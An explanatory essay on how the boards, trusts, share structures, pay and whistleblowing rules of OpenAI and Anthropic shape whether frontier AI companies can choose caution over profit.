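The board held out for five days. On 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive to replace Mira Murati, whom it had appointed two days earlier. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who was still a director and had voted for the dismissal.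 Two days later the board agreed to bring Altman back, and every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

OpenAI's directors lost the dispute over Altman's dismissal because the staff could leave together and Microsoft had the money and chips to employ them. No court overruled the directors, and nobody found a flaw in their authority. Directors who dismiss a popular chief executive need a successor who will stay, evidence they can show to staff, and an explanation ready for the main partners on the first day. OpenAI's board chose an interim chief who soon sided with Altman, and it gave the public few details. Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, though it might still have lost.

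The board had also chosen the most drastic measure available, removing the chief executive. If directors think a model needs three more months of testing, they can order the tests without doing that. Far fewer employees would resign over a late launch than over the loss of their leader.

### OpenAI after October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but no longer have control. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted that it stay in control. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October.

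The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a certain value. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of share that lets it appoint every director, regardless of the size of its stake. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares' votes can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses.

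OpenAI's charter goes much further than PBC law. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" and cannot be liable for obeying this rule. In the $1tn example, an ordinary board may withhold the model if it can find a commercial reason, and a standard PBC's board may withhold it for the public's sake. OpenAI's directors would have to withhold it if they believed its expected harm to humanity exceeded its benefits.

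The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation can therefore take the limited measure that its predecessors passed over in 2023. Unlike OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations to management, the committee can overrule management. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring.

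Seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. The people who are supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure therefore also approve the budgets and sales plans. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, Fortune, 2026), Fried said that Altman had selected the current board, and that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

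Outsiders can't tell how independent the committee is in practice. Its full powers are not public, and OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 doesn't show that the committee is independent, because management can withhold a model without any veto. OpenAI could publish each year how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it demanded further safeguards, without disclosing anything about the models. If the committee reviewed thirty releases and changed none, the attorneys general would have good reason to ask whether the company's preparation was excellent or the committee was a formality.

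They are the only outsiders with clear authority to enforce the Foundation's mission. Fried and Reiter doubted that they would have the will or the means, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests that at least one of them has the will. A federal jury ruled against Musk, a private plaintiff, in *Musk v. OpenAI* on 18 May 2026, after former directors had testified that Altman misled them.

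### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and could design their own structure from the beginning. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company.

The trust could at first appoint one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain a second seat on a set date in 2026 or when Anthropic had raised $5bn, and a third on a set date in 2027 or when the company had raised $6bn, whichever came first in each case. Anthropic raised the money long before those dates. The board later grew to seven directors, and the trust appointed four of them.

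That majority was weaker than it looked. One of the trust's four appointees in April 2026 was Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president. Some decisions, listed in an agreement that Anthropic has not published, could also require the consent of either a director elected by investors or at least 61% of the board. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the trust's appointees could have blocked such a decision but not approved one alone. The trust itself could not veto a sale of the company or the release of a model, and was entitled only to five days' notice of certain large transactions.

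Investors could also abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted it, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe". The size of the required supermajority would rise as the technology grew more powerful, but Anthropic did not publish the figure. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had never demonstrated that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust might have been stronger than AI Lab Watch feared, but Anthropic would have to publish the documents to show it.

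### Five classes of share

Anthropic changed these arrangements for its listing. Its seven founders formed a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, and the prospectus set out five classes of common stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit describe the classes as follows.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no ordinary vote |
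| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |

Class T, F and E shares carry no claim on profits. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four founders who agree can outvote all other shareholders combined. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute that power.

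The trust elects four directors, and the holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, based on a draft of the prospectus, names Dario and Daniela Amodei for two of those three seats and doesn't mention any right for the founders to approve the trust's four directors. By that account, the trust fills its seats freely and Daniela Amodei no longer holds one of them, so the listing made the trust's majority more independent than it was in April.

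The rule for abolishing the trust changed too. According to NPR, dissolving it now takes the approval of all seven founders, including Dario Amodei, and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. The 2023 version protected investors from the trustees, but now investors can't dissolve the trust unless every founder agrees, so Gioino's warning in June that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission no longer holds.

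NPR does not report whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the shareholder majority. If it does, the second condition adds nothing, because seven founders who agree already have a majority. If it doesn't, they would also need support from ordinary shareholders, many of them employees. In a dispute over a dangerous and profitable model, needing that support would protect the trust somewhat more, though perhaps not much, since those shareholders would presumably want the profit.

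The Class F share starts to lose its special power once two or fewer founders, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. Founders leave the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too much of their stock or being dismissed from it for cause. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make it hard for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly.

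### If the trust's directors and the founders disagree

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and the four directors elected by the trust want six more months of tests, but all seven founders want to release it now.

If the release needs the board's approval, the four directors can defeat it by four votes to three. If management can release models on its own authority, the four have to act first by passing a resolution that forbids the release. Voting down a proposal is easier than passing a resolution, so a company that wants its board to be an effective check should require a board vote before any major release. Agreements with private investors usually end when a company lists, but if the old rule requiring 61% on some matters survived and covered these decisions, the four directors could still refuse a release but couldn't order a halt, because they hold only 57% of the votes.

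The directors also need to know when an issue requires their vote. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both are experienced managers but not AI specialists, so they depend on what Anthropic's staff choose to tell them.

If Dario Amodei released the model in defiance of the board, the trust could not dismiss him, but the board could, because directors appoint a company's chief executive. He would keep his board seat, which the founders control. The trust's directors would then be in roughly the same position as OpenAI's directors in November 2023, facing a popular founder and a staff that might follow him, except that all seven founders would oppose them.

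The founders have two lawful ways to prevail over the four directors. Only the trust can remove the directors, but the founders can try to persuade the trustees to do so. Trustees serve one-year terms and consult the company about new appointments, so the founders would at least have a chance to make their case. The founders can also dissolve the trust, but only if all seven founders agree, so a single founder who thought the directors were right could prevent it.

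Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in such a dispute. They would probably need some weeks to organise a vote at a listed company, and would have to explain publicly why they were abolishing a safety body during a safety dispute. The trust's directors could therefore impose a short delay with some confidence. A six-month delay would last only if the founders tolerated it or one of them changed sides.

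The structure works better when the founders are the cautious party. They run the company, so they can decline to propose a release, and their 50.1% vote protects them from shareholders who object. The trust and the founders agreed on restricting Claude Mythos, and Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told NPR that their agreement helped delay its release. Nobody outside the company has yet seen the trust overrule the founders.

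### Founder control without a trust

Several of Anthropic's rivals have no such body. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. No one can remove him for releasing a model, or for withholding one for as long as he likes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to Reuters.

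Shareholders sometimes ask for caution, so insulating a company from them is not a safety measure in itself, though it is often treated as one. Activist investors tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety. A founder with majority control can ignore investors who want more testing as easily as those who want a reckless launch, so the public depends on the judgement of the founder and of whoever inherits his shares.

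Anthropic's seven founders share the same sort of power. A reckless majority would still have to deal with the trust's directors, and a single dissenter could preserve the trust. That is considerably better than relying on one man, but the founders have worked together for years, agree about most things and each own more than $20bn of stock. Even after giving away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged to charity, each would keep over $4bn.

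### Guardians who do too little, and guardians who do too much

Most academic critics expect bodies like the trust and the Foundation to do too little. Trustees have no money at stake and answer to nobody, while founders, investors and employees with shares all push for growth. Tallarita has written that even creative structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive, and a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* called the tendency to put profit first "amoral drift". Karnofsky had also become less hopeful about unusual governance structures by 2025.

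Fried and Reiter accept this criticism and add the opposite concern, which they call Ben & Jerry's risk. Guardians who can override investors may harm those investors and defeat their own mission. Fried and Reiter found only three companies where investors had put money under the control of guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

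When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the long fight that followed. In 2022 Unilever enabled the Israeli firm to sell the ice cream there permanently, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

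Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20bn to $26bn of market value in the months after the announcement. The directors can't have caused all of that, because Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 when investors learned that it had offered £50bn for another company's consumer-health business. But the licence was clearly a failure by the directors' own standards. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

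Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude in their post on the Harvard Law School Forum that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

That is plausible, but much harder to establish than what happened in the ice cream case. Nobody knows whether Sutskever and Murati would have stayed if the board had never acted, or whether a quieter board would have achieved anything. Two years later, the state attorneys general also imposed a stricter charter and a stronger safety committee on OpenAI, and the events of 2023 may have made them more attentive. Three companies, one of which had not yet been through a serious conflict, are too few to show how often such guardians fail.

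The paper also measures failure partly by losses to investors, which is a reasonable measure for someone buying shares. For the public, a guardian who gives up $1bn of the company's expected profit to avoid $10bn of expected damage has done the job well. Fried and Reiter grant that guardians who hurt investors while advancing the mission are working as intended. Their stronger point is that guardians at one or two companies do little good if less careful rivals take up whatever they abandon, because a halt then gains at most roughly the time by which the company leads those rivals.

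Older foundations show that a body without owners can control a large company for decades. A charitable trust appoints the directors of Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both need their company's profits, the trust to fund a school and the foundation to fund medical research, so they seldom have reason to quarrel with investors. OpenAI's Foundation is in a more awkward position because it has to put humanity ahead of profit on questions of safety, but it also owns a stake whose value determines how much it can give away.

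### Writing the rules before they are needed

A company has the most freedom to choose its structure before it raises large sums, which is when Anthropic chose its own. OpenAI restructured later and had to negotiate with investors, employees and two attorneys general, and Fried thinks nobody would have chosen the resulting arrangement. Founders starting now could incorporate as a public benefit corporation from the outset, copy OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, and give a small committee the power to halt a training run or a release. The committee would need its own budget for outside technical advice and the right to question staff without a manager in the room.

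The power to dissolve the trust needs the most careful drafting. If nobody can dissolve it, the company may be stuck with trustees who no longer serve the trust's purpose, as Unilever was. But trustees will avoid any decision that might provoke investors who can dissolve the trust overnight. A sensible compromise would be to let shareholders or founders vote to dissolve it, but have the vote take effect only after 180 days. Any halt the trust's directors had ordered would stand until then, and legislators, customers and employees would have time to learn what the dispute was about.

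When a governance structure fails, the first signs usually appear in company documents. In January 2026, Anthropic's trust had filled only three of its five trustee seats, and a trust that is short of members is easier to influence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the independent trust elects most of its board, and so exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used that exemption to put its president on the committee.

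## Preparing employees and investors for costly decisions

A board that can legally choose caution still needs employees and money for chips. Employees can leave for a rival, and investors can refuse to fund the next round or attach conditions to it. OpenAI's board faced this risk in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Loyalty was one reason, but many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86bn.

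In his Cold Takes post nine months earlier, Karnofsky wrote that he wouldn't want to run a company that had just passed up a very profitable model while angry employees and investors asked what their shares were worth. He therefore advised companies to choose both groups carefully and warn them early.

### What a fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's staff

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it listed on 19 November 2026. Its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232bn of equity, according to NPR, or about $44m each on average. If the company withheld a model and its shares fell 10%, employees would lose about $23bn on paper, or $4.4m each on average.

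NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* values staff's options and restricted stock units at about $232bn, based on a price of $83 a share. Staff held options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, on 1.77bn shares, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the holder meets certain conditions, for another 1.03bn. Staff would pay an average of $2.91 a share to use all the options, or about $5bn in total, which would reduce that value only slightly.

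Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* reports that the average excludes the seven founders. That is plausible, because the total includes only options and stock units, and founders usually own most of their shares outright. A small part of the total may still be theirs, since they also receive some stock and options as pay. If the total did include all their shares, which number 230m to 250m each and about 1.7bn together, the average for everyone else would be roughly $17m.

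Most employees have much less than the average. Anthropic had about 940 people at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of current staff joined later, when the shares were already expensive. Options granted up to the end of 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1m of stock in 2024 would have about $66m once the options vest (when the employee has worked long enough to keep them).

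Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold more than $1m in equity, 2,800 hold more than $10m and nearly 600 hold more than $100m. These estimates, reported in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, come from a model because Anthropic doesn't disclose individual holdings. If they are right, the median employee has a little over $10m and would lose about $1m if the share price fell 10%, while each of the richest 600 would lose at least $10m. For a senior software engineer at Anthropic, $1m is two and a half to three years' base salary.

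Share prices can fall this much for no particular reason. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which cost employees an average of $7.6m on paper. They had nobody to blame for that loss, but they would know whom to blame if a safety decision caused a similar one.

A long halt would also cost them much more than a single withheld model. In the example of the $1tn company, the release that earns $2bn adds 0.2% to its value. An employee with $10m of shares gains $20,000 from the release, but loses an expected $10,000 from the 0.1% chance that a disaster wipes out the company. Withholding the model therefore costs the employee a net $10,000, and hardly anyone with $10m would fight the board over that. But if the board stopped all frontier training for a year and the company lost half its value, the same employee would lose $5m, and could probably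 find a job at a rival within days.

### Choosing people and warning them early

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes one candidate who admitted to the interviewer that this would not make them happy. The question is easy to ask and gives candidates fair warning. It is a weak test, though, because anyone can guess which answer the company wants, and some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

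Past sacrifices are better evidence, such as turning down a higher offer or suffering for raising an awkward problem with a previous employer. A company could also let recruits choose between shares and a smaller amount of cash. Someone who takes $300,000 in cash over $500,000 in shares may care less about the share price, though they may just need the cash.

According to Weinberg, Amodei told investors before the listing that Anthropic had been disciplined about turning down very talented people who did not fit its culture. Staying that selective is hard while the workforce grows more than fivefold in 21 months. Hiring people for their willingness to accept leaders' decisions may also leave a company with staff who accept reckless decisions as calmly as cautious ones.

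Warnings work best before people rely on the value of their shares. An employee who has borrowed against $10m of shares to buy a house will find it hard to stay calm if the price halves, even if they accepted that risk when they were interviewed. An offer letter could state that the company may stop training, hold back a finished model or postpone share sales, and that staff will bear part of the loss. The company could repeat the warning with every new grant of shares. It could also rehearse a halt in training, so that managers know who will explain it and researchers know what they would work on instead.

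### Designing pay so that people can accept a loss

Anthropic encourages its staff to give shares to charity by matching their pledges. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one for each, according to Mint.

Suppose an early employee has $10m of vested shares and pledges half. Her own stake drops to $5m, so a 10% fall in the share price costs her $500,000 instead of $1m. But her chosen charity is due $20m of shares and would lose $2m from the same fall. If she cares about its work as much as about her own money, the pledge has raised her total stake from $10m to $25m. She may find it harder to give up money meant for malaria nets than money meant for a second house. The charity can largely remove this exposure by selling the shares as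 soon as the rules allow.

Employees' special voting shares are also almost entirely proportional to what they have pledged, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees with the most of these votes may well be the most committed to the company's mission, but they also have the most charitable money depending on the share price.

Limits on selling shares protect the share price from heavy selling, but they also keep most of an employee's wealth tied to that price. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2m, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. After the listing, employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% once the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $10m of shares would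 therefore still have $9m exposed until the results come out.

If employees could sell their shares sooner, they would worry less about the price, and more of them could afford to resign over a reckless decision. The company would also lose people who just wanted to stop working, including some from its safety teams. And staff do not always want to sell. In April 2026 Anthropic finished buying shares from staff and other holders at $25.91 each, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the price at which the company listed seven months later, and their colleagues will remember that the next time they can sell.

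Paying employees in cash would remove the link between their pay and the share price. But replacing Anthropic's outstanding stock units with cash at the listing price would have cost about $85bn of the roughly $131bn it had on hand in June. Start-ups have far less cash, which is why they pay in shares. Cash also gives employees less reason to stay.

A company could begin by giving fixed pay, unaffected by the share price, to the people who test models and recommend whether to release them. Their judgement matters most, and there are few enough of them that the company could afford it. Their pay would fall behind their colleagues' whenever the shares rose, and some would move to other teams. The board could also promise all staff that, if it ordered a halt, those who stayed would receive enough new shares to make up half of any fall in the value of their unvested awards over the next six months.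 The new shares would dilute existing shareholders' stakes, so the company should tell investors about the promise before they invest.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employee who can't accept a decision may want to criticise it publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, as Vox reported that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

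Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. He may not have read the clause, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

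Secret terms of this kind are hard to detect because outsiders can't tell whether former employees are silent because they signed such terms or because they have no complaints. A company can remove this doubt by publishing its standard exit agreement and letting anyone who signed an older one talk about it. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements too. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and that October it promised in its frontier safety framework that no future clause would prevent anyone from raising such concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

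### The "Right to Warn" letter and the law

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

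1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has earned;
2. to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

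California has since turned part of this into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the employee monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

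This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while training a model may have to rely on older laws. It does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist. The internal channel also depends on employees trusting it, and they have often had little basis for doing so. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven leading AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and it had done so after the controversy over its exit agreements. An employee deciding whether to complain needs to know who will read the complaint and whether it can reach the board without passing through the manager it concerns.

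### Warnings and leaks

Karnofsky also worried that employees and investors might leak sensitive and possibly dangerous information. This makes the promise not to punish people who publish confidential material the hardest of the four for a careful company to make. The letter's signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists, but thought that people should otherwise stay free to go to the public.

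Employees can usually give a useful warning without revealing dangerous details. Suppose an employee finds that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and that managers plan to release the model anyway. She can tell the attorney general which test the model failed, when it failed, and who approved the release. If officials do nothing, she can tell the public that the model failed a test that the company's own policy requires models to pass before release.

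Security is a harder subject because a detailed complaint about weak defences would help a thief. People also disagree about what counts as a leak. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI said it did not dismiss him for raising security concerns. Outsiders can't tell who was right, and neither could colleagues who were considering writing to the board themselves.

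A company could set clear rules by publishing a short list of what staff may never disclose outside official channels, such as model weights, unfixed security flaws and instructions for weapons, and allowing honest criticism of everything else. Regulators would need secure systems to receive complaints and enough technical staff to understand them. Tighter security also means that fewer employees can see sensitive work, so fewer can notice problems with it.

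### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, the researcher whose warning Jensen Huang dismissed, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and went straight to the public. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Three years, the figure given for his time at Anthropic in the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), was his total time at both companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and shares there begin to vest after six. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity by leaving.

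That sacrifice makes it hard to doubt his sincerity. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still held OpenAI stock. But he also criticised OpenAI and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt both companies. Coxon could still be wrong about the risk, and he did not claim to have uncovered misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he worried pressure to win the race would make companies skip steps in overseeing their models.

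SB 53 would have done little for him, because his job was to train models, not assess their risks, he reported no breach, and he spoke to the public. He had also resigned, so he did not need protection from dismissal, but a colleague who shared his fears and wanted to keep working would have needed it.

One colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. It is a good sign that a senior employee can write this under his own name, though Hubinger was not really contradicting his chief executive, who has warned of catastrophe for years.

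A single resignation is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, but repeated departures from the same team are more worrying. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left. This was one former employee's count, and some of those people went on to do similar work at Anthropic, so they were lost to OpenAI but not to the field. A company could publish the yearly turnover of its safety staff beside that of its other researchers, and let an outside body interview those who leave.

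### Choosing investors and capping their returns

Investors have less influence than employees over daily work, but a company that needs billions of dollars every year or two has to keep them willing to invest. The simplest precaution is to take money from people who share the company's concerns. Several of Anthropic's early backers did, including Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake for about $500m. But FTX then went bankrupt, and in 2024 its administrators sold the stake to buyers Anthropic could not fully choose, including an Abu Dhabi state fund.

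Companies also find it harder to be selective about investors as they raise larger sums. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He was unhappy about it, but wrote that it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

Companies can limit investors' votes, as Anthropic does with its share classes, or their profits, as OpenAI tried to do. From 2019, investors in the first round of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10m investment would otherwise have paid $3bn, the investor would get $1bn and the nonprofit would get $2bn. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

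A cap makes investors more cautious only when their stake is worth nearly as much as the cap allows. Suppose a careful plan would certainly turn the $10m stake into $1.2bn, while a reckless plan has an even chance of yielding $4bn or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $2bn on average, so the investor prefers it. With a $1bn cap, the careful plan pays $1bn and the reckless one pays $500m on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

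Now suppose the company is at an earlier stage. The careful plan would make the stake worth $200m, and the reckless one offers an even chance of $1bn or nothing. The cap doesn't affect either result, so the investor would still prefer the gamble, which is worth $500m on average. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, so they could still gain a great deal from more risk. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2023 to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

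Later investors wanted the cap removed. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn, on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. This was a serious threat because OpenAI would have had to repay the debt and could not have done so out of its earnings. It expected to lose about $5bn that year on revenue of about $3.7bn. It would have had to find new investors, who would probably have demanded the same changes. SoftBank later reserved the right to cut a planned investment to $20bn if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, which removed the cap.

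OpenAI's directors kept their legal authority throughout, but using it to preserve the old structure would have cost billions of dollars. When new funding depends on changing who controls a company or what investors may earn, outsiders should suspect that investors are making decisions that belong to the board. The press reported the condition on OpenAI's funding a year before the restructuring, which gave the attorneys general time to insist that the nonprofit keep control.

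### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

In a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, Anthropic warned investors that its mission might cost them money. It said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of its ordinary shares. It also said it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, although they were commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. That choice is only partly a sacrifice, because the research also produces the models that Anthropic sells.

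The version that Anthropic made public in October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might improve too quickly for it to adequately safeguard them, and that AI systems might cause large-scale harm without human involvement. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the company also told investors it could not assure them it would achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The columnist complained that public shareholders would have no say in running the company. That is slightly exaggerated, because they can vote, though they cannot outvote the founders.

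Warnings like these make it harder for shareholders to claim later that nobody told them. The warnings did not deter buyers, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Some buyers may have understood the risk and thought the likely profits justified it. Others probably mistook the warnings for legal boilerplate, which is easy to do when the boilerplate runs to 93 pages.

thezvi, who went through the prospectus closely, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. According to him, the company presents AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and expects to lose to its rivals without it. An investor could reasonably conclude from this that Anthropic would not slow down much. thezvi concluded that it would not do so alone, though its later decision to delay a training run by six weeks is a small counterexample.

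Investors would learn more from a warning that named a decision and its cost, and those who read it could not later claim to be surprised. For example, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn. The company could say that its board would withhold its best model for six months if the model failed certain tests, and that losing a tenth of sales over that time would cost about $3.4bn at that quarter's rate.

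### Going public, or waiting

The price of a private company's shares changes every few months, when the company raises money or buys shares from its staff. A listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day, so everyone can see how investors respond to a decision. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the stock will react when a safety decision hurts profits, and that investors will then have reason to press the company. The founders can resist that pressure, but employees watch the share price too. If it falls, the company also has to give them more shares to provide the same pay. A $415,000 grant takes 5,000 shares at $83 each, but 10,000 at $41.50.

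Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure, and that the money had strengthened its position. He has a point. The company raised another $26bn privately on top of the public offering, and shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares but can't demand their money back from the company. OpenAI lacked that protection in 2024. But Anthropic has committed to roughly $450bn of cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, so it still depends on customers and may need investors again.

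OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but said that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work needed on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The interview's headline, in Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), also said that markets were not the reason.

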